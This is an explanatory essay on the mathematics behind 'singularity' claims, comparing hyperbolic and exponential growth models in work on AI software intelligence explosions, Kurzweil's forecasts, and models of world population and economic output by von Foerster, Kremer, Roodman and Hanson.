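Factories matter less if AI improves only software, meaning the algorithms, training methods and data that developers use on chips they already have. Tom Davidson's 2023 report on take-off speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, called runaway improvement of this kind a "software-only singularity". Eth and Davidson (2025) renamed the concept a "software intelligence explosion" in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought. The mathematics still involved growth to infinity, although the new name no longer referred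 to it.

An imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month illustrates how a calculation of self-improvement can reach infinity. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling needs three papers, the two researchers finish them in a month and a half. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, and the number of researchers doubles each time, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The times add up to eight months, when the calculated efficiency becomes infinite. But if every doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress keeps slowing.

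Eth and Davidson measure the balance with r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. This is in effect the exponent in Moravec's model, V = W^r, with V as software and W as accumulated research.

Doubling the software level requires accumulated research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. Twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the one before. Doublings therefore get faster if r is above 1 and slower if r is below 1. The table shows how long they take if the first takes 30 days.

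| r | Time for each doubling | Doublings in the first year | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer than the last | 5 | never |
| 1 | the same as the last | 12 | never |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter than the last | 17 | about 22 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter than the last | no limit | about 9 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter than the last | no limit | about 81 days |

Progress can still be fast in a fizzle. When r is 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in the first year, which Eth and Davidson compare to the pace of AI progress from all sources, including hardware, at the time they wrote.

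As r grows without limit, the ratio falls toward one half, which gives Yudkowsky's series. Yudkowsky in effect assumed that research never gets harder. That was a reasonable approximation for computer hardware, where Davidson estimated that r was historically about 7, perhaps somewhat less. If r is 7, each doubling takes 55% as long as the last, and the total time rises from Yudkowsky's four years to about four and a half. Diminishing returns were a much smaller problem for the argument than the factories were.

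For software, r is harder to estimate. Estimating it requires comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of the research behind it, and Eth and Davidson relied largely on work by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's central estimate of r was 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson raised these figures to roughly 1 to 4 because efficiency leaves out some kinds of progress, such as new capabilities. They guessed the size of each adjustment, which was up to a factor of two.

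### When computing power runs short

All of that software progress happened while researchers were getting more and more chips. Researchers need chips to run experiments, so the growth in hardware may have made the better algorithms possible. If so, a million AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would spend most of their time waiting for results. More hardware also let researchers work at new scales, where good algorithms were easy to find because nobody had looked yet. With fixed hardware, those easy discoveries would stop.

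Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power that experiments need. If an algorithm let a laptop train a system the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Researchers can also extrapolate from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could also design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early.

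The reply works only if small experiments remain informative. Eth and Davidson concede in a footnote that if the best system were a "GPT-12", researchers might learn little from tests on something the size of GPT-3. They cut their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2, and put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that hardware stays fixed and that people don't prevent it.

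Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power. In a bakery whose ovens are all full, for example, extra bakers help only if they find a way to bake with fewer ovens. Their baseline estimate was that labour and computing power are strong substitutes, which would make an intelligence explosion more likely. But they found that the answer depends heavily on how research works. Computing power could still limit progress if discoveries require experiments at the scale of the largest systems. Their data were also limited, particularly on wages and on computing power used for research.

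Training time is another obstacle, since developers may need months to train each new system. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months. But the 41st run would have to take less than a minute. If runs have some minimum length, Ord's argument about rounds of improvement rules out the infinity.

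Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objected to a single parameter because it implies that enough weak researchers could replace any strong one. For example, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. Tadepalli separated capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets out of a given stock of chips. Returns on both have to exceed 1. Otherwise, either the remaining human tasks slow the research, or the fixed stock of chips is spread too thinly over the automated ones.

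Using recent data, he estimated returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide margins of error. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations, which is close to the earlier guesses. The results aren't quite comparable, though, because he left out the computing power that researchers need for experiments and training. Including it could lower the odds.

Cunningham and colleagues studied the feedback that already exists while humans still do much of the research. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point rise in a standard index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been roughly 9% since coding agents arrived, and think it has been rising.

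Tadepalli defines an explosion by a growth rate that keeps rising, but notes that one could equally define it as a technological singularity, in which the level of technology becomes infinite in finite time. In his model, both definitions require the same conditions because he holds the exponents constant, as in the table above. If r drifted down towards 1 as the software improved, growth could accelerate forever without reaching infinity.

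### The limit comes first

In Hanson's 1998 collection of comments on Vinge, one contributor wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", by which he meant glitches and failures of power or support. But not every resistive term prevents a singularity. If dx/dt = x² and x starts at 1, x reaches infinity at t = 1. Subtracting a drag of x/2 only postpones the infinity to t = 1.39. Subtracting a drag of x³/1000 removes it, because x³ grows faster than x². x still climbs along almost the same curve at first, but it passes 500 just after t = 1 and levels off at 1,000.

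Physical limits have a similar effect to the stronger drag. Eth and Davidson point out that signals take time to cross a chip and that a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of different programs. The value of r must fall near these limits and is zero at them, because more research no longer helps. Eth and Davidson see no reason for the limits to lie just above human ability, since humans are presumably just the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science.

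Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill guess that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before it reaches its limits. Better chip technology might add a factor of a million, and more chip factories a factor of 100,000 with the energy available on Earth. They also suggest that progress could not be much faster than one doubling a day. These numbers are very uncertain, but they are finite, so a model that includes them has no singularity. The word "singularity" then describes how the equation behaves before it reaches those limits.

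In the example of the AI that writes papers, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months, on about day 243. A trillionfold improvement takes 40 doublings, and with no limit on speed the software would complete the last of them less than four minutes before that moment. If it can double its efficiency at most once a day, it falls behind the equation from day 240, after 15 doublings. It then grows exponentially, doubling every day. By day 243 it is about 260,000 times as efficient as at the start, and by about day 265 it is a trillion times as efficient.

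## Kurzweil: a singularity built on exponential growth

The best-known book on the singularity, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, is based on exponential growth rather than on any of these hyperbolic models. By 2020 it had sold 255,000 copies in 17 languages, according to Kurzweil's anniversary page *Celebrating* (2020). Kurzweil knew that an exponential curve never reaches infinity. The book's appendix includes the equation for a curve that does, which he considered and rejected.

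### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil named the law of accelerating returns in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and set it out more fully in a 2001 essay of the same name. He argued that an evolutionary process uses the methods from one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress rises exponentially. He treated biology and technology as a single process of this kind, in which DNA allowed life to experiment faster and computers help engineers design better computers.

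Kurzweil accepted that any one technology follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest. But each time one method had reached its limits, another had replaced it. Computing had moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, then vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits, and their successive S-curves together formed a continuing exponential.

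Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. He seems to have reached this figure by applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. If the rate instead rises continuously, the total is about 14,800. Both totals are finite, and the same exponential growth continues past 2100.

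This exponential is easy to turn into a hyperbola by accident. Kurzweil wrote that the whole 20th century had achieved about 20 years' worth of progress at the rate of 2000, that the next 20 years' worth would take 14 years, and that the same amount again would take seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, continued the series by halving: 3.5 years, 1.75 and so on. In the fifteenth round, less than 28 years from the start, all the change of the 20th century fits into eight hours. Bess presented this as the absurd result of exponential growth, but his intervals keep halving, as Yudkowsky's did, so the series is a hyperbola that reaches infinity after 28 years. If the rate of progress instead doubles every decade, the intervals are about 12.5 years, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8. The second is about half the first, but each later interval shrinks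 by a smaller fraction, and the fifteenth still takes about 11 months.

### A growth rate that grows

Kurzweil claimed that information technology improves faster than exponentially. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculating machines on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line, and the points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He attributed this to people spending more on improving computers as computers became more useful.

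The model is in the appendix to the 2005 book, Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let V be computing power per unit of cost, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the resources that people devote to computing:

V = c₁·W

dW/dt = c₂·N·V

With N constant, knowledge and computing power grow exponentially. With N itself growing exponentially, they grow double-exponentially. Kurzweil fitted the data of the 20th century with the formula

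S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The doubling time in this formula is about four years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950, 1.2 years in 2000 and eight months in 2045. The growth rate takes some 57 years to double. Nothing unusual happens to the curve in 2045 or at any other date.

On the next page Kurzweil wrote equations that do have a singularity. One is dW/dt = W^a with a greater than 1, and he remarked that even the "modest" W² is enough. Another is dW/dt = C^W, which is Moravec's equation with a different base. He set them aside because he found it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge, given apparently finite resources of matter and energy", and because the trends so far matched a double exponential. Finite resources rule out endless exponential growth as well, so only the trend data can decide between the curves. He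 also called it conservative to assume that computing power is merely proportional to knowledge, because inventions usually multiply one another's effects. If they always did, his model would become Moravec's and reach infinity.

Kurzweil preferred to add a term W·ln W, based on an argument that the value of a network with n members grows as n·log n. That makes his equation similar to the x·log x case, so W grows just slowly enough to stay finite at every finite time.

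The extra acceleration does not appear in Kurzweil's later figures. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, which is a doubling every 16 months over some 18 years. The double-exponential formula gives a factor of about 220,000 from 2005 to 2023, with doubling times that shrink from 14 months to 11. Kurzweil now describes the trend from 1939 to 2023 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth.

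### A definition and a date

In "The Six Epochs", the first chapter of his 2005 book, Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it leaves human life "irreversibly transformed". This definition doesn't mention a curve. He introduces exponential growth when he explains von Neumann's remark about an "essential singularity". He takes acceleration to mean that human progress is exponential, and singularity to mean that exponential growth starts almost unnoticed and turns explosive "beyond the knee of the curve". Ulam had not mentioned any type of curve. Kurzweil's reading applies the mathematical term for a point where a function breaks down to the steep-looking part of an exponential, which has no such point.

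Kurzweil put the Singularity in 2045. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts of AI, reconstructs his calculation from the book. All living human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second. Kurzweil expected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new computers would match the capacity of all human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, and each year's new computers would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He judged this later change profound enough to count as the Singularity, but not the one in the early 2030s.

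AI Impacts saw no reason why a billion should be the threshold, or why adding machines equal to all of humanity every year would not disrupt human life. If spending stays at a trillion dollars a year, Kurzweil's formula puts a thousandfold ratio in 2034, a millionfold one in 2042 and a billionfold one in 2049. (His appendix also gives 2049 as the year when $1,000 buys the capacity of the human race, a few years later than the main text does.) Kurzweil's date therefore depends on how much computing he thought it would take to transform human life, whereas Solomonoff's infinity point followed from his equation.

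The calculation covers only hardware. For the software, Kurzweil relied on brain scanning. He said its resolution was doubling every year, and he expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s.

### Kurzweil's explanations of the word

Kurzweil addressed the question of infinity before critics raised it. In the 2001 essay he wrote that progress would "appear to explode into infinity" from the limited viewpoint of people today, while growth rates remained finite. He repeated this in the 2005 book, where the Singularity "represents the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth". Mathematically there would be "no discontinuity, no rupture", but the changes would seem to tear the fabric of history. He added that it would look this way to people who had not enhanced their brains. Those who had merged with their technology would speed up along with it and presumably notice no break.

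The same chapter includes a graph of 1/x and an account of collapsing stars, which might well lead a reader to expect something to become infinite. Some pages later, Kurzweil says "one reason" for the word is that people cannot look past the Singularity's "event horizon" and fully understand what lies beyond. The event horizon is the only reason he gives in *A Singularity Q + A* (2005), a set of questions and answers about the book.

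Kurzweil rejected the idea of infinity most firmly in 2006, when he answered an essay by Kevin Kelly, who had interviewed Vinge for *Wired*. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) wrote that the metaphor refers "not to a point of infinity, but rather to the event horizon" of a black hole, so "discussions of infinity are not relevant". He explained that densities at the horizon are merely large enough to make it hard to see past. The physics is slightly wrong, because nothing at a horizon has to be dense.

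In the 2024 book, Kurzweil returned to comparing the singularity to division by zero and to the centre of a black hole, the "infinitely dense point" where the known laws of physics fail. He called his use of the term a metaphor and said that exponential growth "does not imply infinity". He chose the metaphor because it "captures our inability to comprehend such a radical shift" at humanity's present level of intelligence. He kept 2045 as the date of the singularity.

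Kurzweil's reason for using the word is close to Vinge's, but he finds it difficult, not impossible, to see beyond the horizon. He describes the other side in detail, down to robots the size of blood cells that will carry signals to and from neurons. That makes an event horizon an odd metaphor for his view. He defended it in 2006 by pointing out that the faint radiation from a black hole may carry some information out, and that physicists can in any case infer what happens inside.

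### The countdown chart

Although Kurzweil rejected infinite growth, his book contains a chart that implies it. The chart, "Countdown to Singularity", shows milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. For each milestone, the horizontal axis gives how many years ago it happened, and the vertical axis gives the number of years until the next one. Cells came two billion years after the origin of life, and the World Wide Web came 14 years after the personal computer. Both axes are logarithmic, with each step a factor of ten, and the points lie close to a straight line.

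A straight line of this slope means that each interval is a fixed fraction of the time left before the date we count back from. If the fraction is a half, a milestone 1,000 years before that date is followed by another after 500 years, the next after 250 more, then 125, and so on, so infinitely many milestones fit into the 1,000 years. The number of milestones per year is 2 divided by the time left, so it grows hyperbolically.

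Exponential growth would look different. If intervals halve every decade, as Kurzweil thought, and one lasts ten years today, then a thousand years ago an interval lasted about 10^31 years, but the universe is only a little more than 10^10 years old. A single exponential can describe a century or so of this history, or billions of years with hardly any change in the most recent million, but not both.

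In *The Singularity*, a September 2005 post on the *Washington Monthly* blog, Kevin Drum asked why the Singularity was still 40 years away when the chart seemed to put it "right on our doorstep". He extended the line to the present, where the interval shrinks to nothing. Kelly took up the point in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), arguing that the singularity on such a chart always falls "now". On a chart drawn in 1800, it would have fallen in 1800. When Kelly reposted the essay twenty years later, he called the technological singularity "an ongoing illusion".

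Kelly is right that the end date comes from where one starts counting, but the same milestones can't lie on a straight line for every starting point. Suppose they really converge on a date around 2030. A chart-maker counting back from 1800 would find that the intervals stopped shrinking at about a century, so the line would level off at its recent end. To straighten it, he would have to add milestones from his own lifetime, such as the lightning rod and the hot-air balloon. People in any age might do that, because recent inventions look important to those who lived through them. So Kelly's argument is a stronger objection to the list of events than to the axes.

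Kurzweil replied that Drum's extension was "utterly invalid". He wrote that one may extend a straight line only if the time axis is an ordinary one, and that the chart was meant only to show that evolution had accelerated. But readers can still follow the line down to ten years ago, or one, and read off an interval, even though an axis of years before the present has no room for the future and puts zero infinitely far away. If even that is forbidden, the chart, titled "Countdown to Singularity", does not show a singularity approaching.

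Both men also called the chart exponential. Kelly thought exponential growth appears as a straight line on a log-log graph, but that happens on a graph with only one logarithmic axis. Because both misidentified the curve, neither mentioned that the chart was the one place in the book where a literal singularity might be found.

### Korotayev's hyperbola

The Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, did the calculation that they had skipped. He couldn't trace the sources of the main chart, so he used a similar one, which Kurzweil had based on 28 milestones compiled by the physicist Theodore Modis. Korotayev replaced each interval with its inverse, the number of milestones per year, and looked for the end date that gave the best fit. The result was

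y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where y is the number of milestones per year and t is the calendar year. In 1829, 200 years before the end, this gives about one milestone a century, and in the year 29 about one a millennium.

The fit has an R² of 0.999, where 1 would be perfect. In a later version, *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025), Korotayev gives an R² of 0.28 for the best exponential, which badly misses the present pace by putting it at about one milestone every 140,000 years. A list by another physicist, Alexander Panov, which Korotayev says was independent of Modis's, gives a hyperbola that goes to infinity in 2027.

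These figures do establish that the milestones aren't exponential, but the R² of 0.999 is less impressive than it looks. Each milestone must come before the end date, so every interval is some fraction of the time left. If those fractions were random, anywhere between a fifth and four fifths, the points would stray from the line by a factor of about two, but the R² would still be above 0.99 because the chart covers more than eight powers of ten. Any list that grows steadily sparser towards the distant past will produce such a line, whether the cause is evolution or the way people remember history. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, had already asked whether such trends were a game of connect-the-dots with an arbitrary selection of milestones. Kurzweil answered in *One Half an Argument* that more points made his trends clearer, but he defended this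 with the price and performance of calculating machines, which people can measure. For the milestones, his 2005 book combines fifteen lists, but if the compilers all know recent history best, their lists would share a bias towards recent events.

The date is also much less certain than the shape. Moving it from 2029 to 2059 changes the time left by only about 2% for an event in the year 500 and by 23% for one in 1900, so only the last few milestones can determine the date. If there was a milestone in 1995, the formula puts the next ones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. An enthusiast could easily match these dates to landmarks in AI, starting with the breakthrough of neural networks in image recognition in 2012 and GPT-3 in 2020. But it is hard to judge so soon whether GPT-3 belongs in a list with the invention of agriculture.

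Korotayev was puzzled that Kurzweil printed a graph of 1/x a few pages after the milestone chart and didn't notice that the curves had the same form. But Korotayev overstated the point when he wrote that the function was "not known to Kurzweil himself". Korotayev's formula obeys dy/dt = y²/2.054, which is the "modest" equation in Kurzweil's appendix with a different constant, so Kurzweil knew the equation but never connected it with the chart.

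Korotayev read 2029 as a likely turning point, after which the pace of change would begin a long decline. He didn't expect infinitely many milestones that year either, and saw no reason to think technology would accelerate by many orders of magnitude around then.

### The knee of the curve

Kurzweil's exponential curve has no date at which it breaks down, so he used its "knee" to mark the approach of the Singularity. He defined the knee as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, shortly before it turns explosive. In 2005 he wrote that both computing and the general pace of innovation were beginning to reach it.

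*Singularity is near* (2005), a blog post from the same month as Drum's, objected, "Exponential curves do not have knees." If a quantity doubles every year, it stays in the bottom eighth of a ten-year chart until year 7 and then shoots up. On a twenty-year chart, the same thing happens in year 17, and year 7 lies on what looks like a flat line. The bend is always near the right-hand edge, so on a chart that ends at the present, it seems recent. Kelly later illustrated this with drawings by Philip Winston, in which each stretch that looks vertical becomes part of the flat section as the curve continues. By contrast, changing the vertical scale cannot move the date at which a hyperbola reaches infinity.

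Kurzweil conceded in his 2006 reply that an exponential "looks the same everywhere". The knee he meant was in its effects. The Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in three years, and only a few thousand scientists cared. A decade later, growth at the same rate from 10 million to 80 million changed the world. A parable in his book makes the same point. Lily pads that double every few days cover less than 1% of a lake when its owner goes on holiday, and seven doublings later the fish are dead. The owner's surprise is real, but it depends on the size of the lake as well as on the growth of the lilies.

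A lake also limits growth. Modis, whose milestones Kurzweil had used, made such limits his main argument in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He agreed that exponentials have no knees, and added that nature has no lasting exponentials either, only the early parts of S-curves. By the time an S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, it has fallen visibly below the exponential, by about 15%. Modis thought that growth can't have a serious impact on society until it reaches about a tenth of its ceiling. So a trend at Kurzweil's knee, which still looks exponential but has begun to matter, is at roughly a tenth of its ceiling. From cases such as American oil production, Modis concluded that such a trend could grow at most another fourteenfold.

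Computing has already exceeded this limit. By Kurzweil's figure, a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing power in the early 2020s as in 2005, when he placed computing at the knee of the curve. That is 800 times the growth Modis allowed. Computers began to matter to people long before they came near any physical limit, unlike the lilies, which people notice only shortly before they fill the lake.

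## Growth curves for population and the economy

The milestones on Kurzweil's chart depend on who picks them, but population can be counted, at least roughly. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois reported in *Science* that the world's population was growing along a hyperbola. They called their paper "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", after the day on which their formula goes to infinity. They wrote of an "interesting singularity" at that date, using the word in its mathematical sense.

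### The doomsday equation

Most animals multiply more slowly when they are crowded, because they compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues suspected that humans do the opposite. Because people can communicate, a larger population can form a larger "coalition" against nature, which improves living conditions and lets the population grow faster. They assumed that the growth rate rises with some power of the population, and fitted the resulting curve to 24 published estimates running from the time of Christ almost to 1958:

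N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the world's population and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola, and each doubling takes about half the time left before the end date. That date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so naming a Friday the 13th, also von Foerster's birthday, was a joke.

The table compares the formula with the real population. The real figures up to 1990 come from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the later ones are rounded United Nations estimates.

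| Year | Formula, in billions | Actual, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years, the real population was larger than the formula predicted. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby pointed out that it was ahead in "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", published in *Science* in 1987. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, it was still ahead in 1994, about halfway to the doomsday date. Population fell behind the formula soon afterwards, and the date has now passed.

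The formula failed because it requires the growth rate to keep rising with the population. Its growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.5% in 1960, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (David Roodman, 2020) puts the peak of the real rate at 2.1%, in 1968. The rate has since fallen by half, as women in most of the world have had fewer children. Even without that fall, biology would have kept the population from following the formula. If women of childbearing age are a quarter of the population and each has a baby every year, the population grows by at most 25% a year, and the formula's rate is higher than that from late 2022 onward.

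Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported that von Foerster didn't really believe the population would become infinite. He wanted to draw attention to a policy. The *Science* paper argued that food would not run out, because technology had kept up for a hundred generations, and that people would have to limit their own numbers. It proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold families to a little over two children.

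The paper also argues for taking the date seriously. With the population figures of his own time, Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These estimates appear to converge on a real event, but the date is less certain than this suggests. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, notes that a curve with an exponent of 1.17 that reaches infinity around 2100 also fits reasonably well. The formula also fails for the distant past, since it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

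### More people, more ideas, more people

Kremer replaced the "coalition" with an economic mechanism. Inventing an idea costs the same however many people use it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, ten times as many people will produce ten times as many inventions, and everyone can use each invention. For most of history, better technology led to larger populations rather than lasting gains in income, because populations grew until income fell back to subsistence level.

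In the simplest version of his model, A is the level of technology, p is population, and the amount of land is fixed. Output is

Y = A·p^α

where α is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per person is Y/p = A·p^(α−1). Population grows until income per person falls to the subsistence level ȳ, so

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Kremer suggests that α is about two thirds. The outer exponent is then 3, so a doubling of technology supports eight times as many people. If each person adds to technology at the rate g, its growth rate is g·p, and the growth rate of population is

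(dp/dt)/p = g·p/(1−α)

The growth rate is proportional to the population, so dp/dt is proportional to p². This is the hyperbolic growth equation with ε = 1, which the 1960 paper had found by fitting a curve.

Kremer tested this on population estimates that go back a million years. Between 1,000,000 BC and 1960 the population rose about 24,000-fold, and its annual growth rate rose about 6,800-fold, from 0.0003% to 2%. The two are not exactly proportional, and the early numbers are little more than educated guesses, but a constant growth rate is out of the question. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another, where ideas could not spread from one to the next. Those that began with more people had faster growth in both technology and population. (The model doesn't predict this for countries in contact. Belgium, in Kremer's example, has fewer people than Zaire but can use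 inventions from everywhere.)

The model's weakest assumption is that each person always improves technology by the same percentage, however advanced it already is. Kremer therefore tried a version in which each invention adds only a fixed amount. The population growth rate then rises with p^(2/3) instead of p, which still leads to infinity, though more slowly. This loop can explode under stronger diminishing returns than the AI software loop can. The returns parameter r has to be above 1 for an explosion in AI software, but only above one third in Kremer's model, because doubling technology there supports eight times as many potential inventors.

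The loop broke at the step from technology to people. Later in his paper, Kremer assumes that population takes time to catch up with technology, so income rises in the meantime. If people with high incomes then choose to have fewer children, population growth eventually slows, as it did after the 1960s. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019) called 1960 "the year the singularity was cancelled". He suggested that AI might bring it back, because money could then buy more researchers without anyone having more children.

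### Roodman's model of world output

Total output may be a better measure of a society's capacity to invent than population is. Its growth has slowed less, and it accelerated more sharply in the past. According to *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), output per person above subsistence rose roughly in proportion to world population until 1973. The total surplus therefore grew with the square of the population. If population follows C/(t* − t), the surplus follows a constant divided by (t* − t)². Both become infinite at t*, but each doubling of the surplus takes 29% of the time left, compared with 50% for population.

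Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, studied gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His series starts with 4 million people producing $400 each a year, or $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, and ends at $73.6 trillion. The points lie close to a straight line when plotted against the number of years before 2047 with both axes logarithmic. If the line continues, world output reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, and becomes infinite in 2047.

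A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so Roodman added a random term. He used stochastic calculus, which financial economists use to model share prices. At every moment, random shocks raise or lower output, and the new level affects later growth. An early run of luck can therefore bring the take-off forward by thousands of years. Of twenty simulated histories that started in 10,000 BCE, one exploded by 3000 BCE, while others had still not exploded by 5000 CE.

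Roodman's model makes infinite output almost inevitable, although he had hoped that including randomness would make it only a possibility. Starting from output in 2019, the fitted model gives 2047 as the median date at which output becomes infinite, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. It gives a 1 in 10^69 chance that this never happens. These figures leave out the most important uncertainty, which is whether the model has the right form.

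Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories. Roodman had fitted the model to the same series, which weakens this as evidence for the model. In a harder test, he fitted the model only to data up to a certain date and then predicted the next observation. When he used data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions. The observations for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, and the four since 1990 were all at low percentiles. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly. Growth in the 19th century was faster than the model predicted from earlier data, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

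The slowdown also shows up in doubling times. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post that uses a different series, finds that the first doubling of world output after the year 0 took about 1,000 years. The next seven took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. The one after that took 20 years, and the next was taking even longer. Roodman's straight line predicts that the doubling that ended in 2019 would take about 13 years, but in his data it took 19. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth in the last half-century has lagged far behind the long-term trend.

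### Why steady growth needs explaining

Economists usually expect steady growth. In Robert Solow's standard model, people reinvest part of what they produce in machines, but technology improves at a fixed rate whatever they do, so growth settles at a constant percentage. Roodman changed the model by letting people invest in technology as they invest in everything else.

He gives an example with four inputs: labour, capital, skills and technology. Each starts at 1, and so does output. In every generation, each input grows by the economy's annual output at the start of that generation. After one generation, all four inputs are at 2. Twice as many workers, machines and skills double output, and better technology doubles it again, to 4. In the second generation, each input grows from 2 to 6, and output grows to 36. After the third, the inputs are at 42 and output is 1,764. Output has multiplied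 by 4, then by 9, then by 49.

This calculation never reaches infinity if it is done generation by generation, just as Ord's rounds of AI improvement don't. Roodman notes that real innovations also take time to adopt. Solow once joked about the difference between the two kinds of growth, saying that it is one thing to say that a quantity will eventually pass any bound, and another to say that it will do so "before Christmas".

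Roodman doesn't expect infinite output in 2047 or at any other time. He takes the infinity in his model as a sign that the model becomes inaccurate before that point, and that the world economy is unstable. When he added natural resources that production depletes to the model, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. He thinks that if the old pattern continues, another economic explosion will follow, most plausibly through AI, and that it "could be big".

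Six years later, Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, again finds a median explosion date of 2047. He contrasts this with the common expectation that world growth will fall to 2.5% a year or less as populations stop growing and poorer countries catch up. He doesn't choose between the two, but observes that accelerating growth is easier to explain in theory than constant growth. That seems right, but a theory that explains ten thousand years of acceleration also has to explain why growth has not accelerated for fifty years. Population is the obvious candidate, since it is the part of the loop that changed.

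### Hanson's jumps

Roodman's errors, too low in the 19th century and too high since 1990, are what one would expect if the economy had jumped from one exponential to a faster one. Robin Hanson had proposed such a history two decades earlier. Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, found that three exponentials in combination fit two million years of world output well. He dated the first version 11 September 1998, in the same month as his argument with Vinge about whether the singularity was a coherent idea. He announced the result on the Extropians list under the title *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*

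Ten years later, Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum, defined a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends" followed by very rapid change. At least two have already happened by this definition, the coming of farming and the Industrial Revolution.

| Era | Doubling time | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | 7 |
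| Industry | about 15 years | 10 by 2008 |

Growth became about 250 times as fast at the first jump and 60 times as fast at the second. Each jump took less time than the economy had previously taken to double. If another jump follows the pattern, the world economy will double every three weeks to three months. (Hanson wrote "from a week to a month", which is faster than his own factors imply.) If each era also lasts about the same number of doublings, the next jump is due about now.

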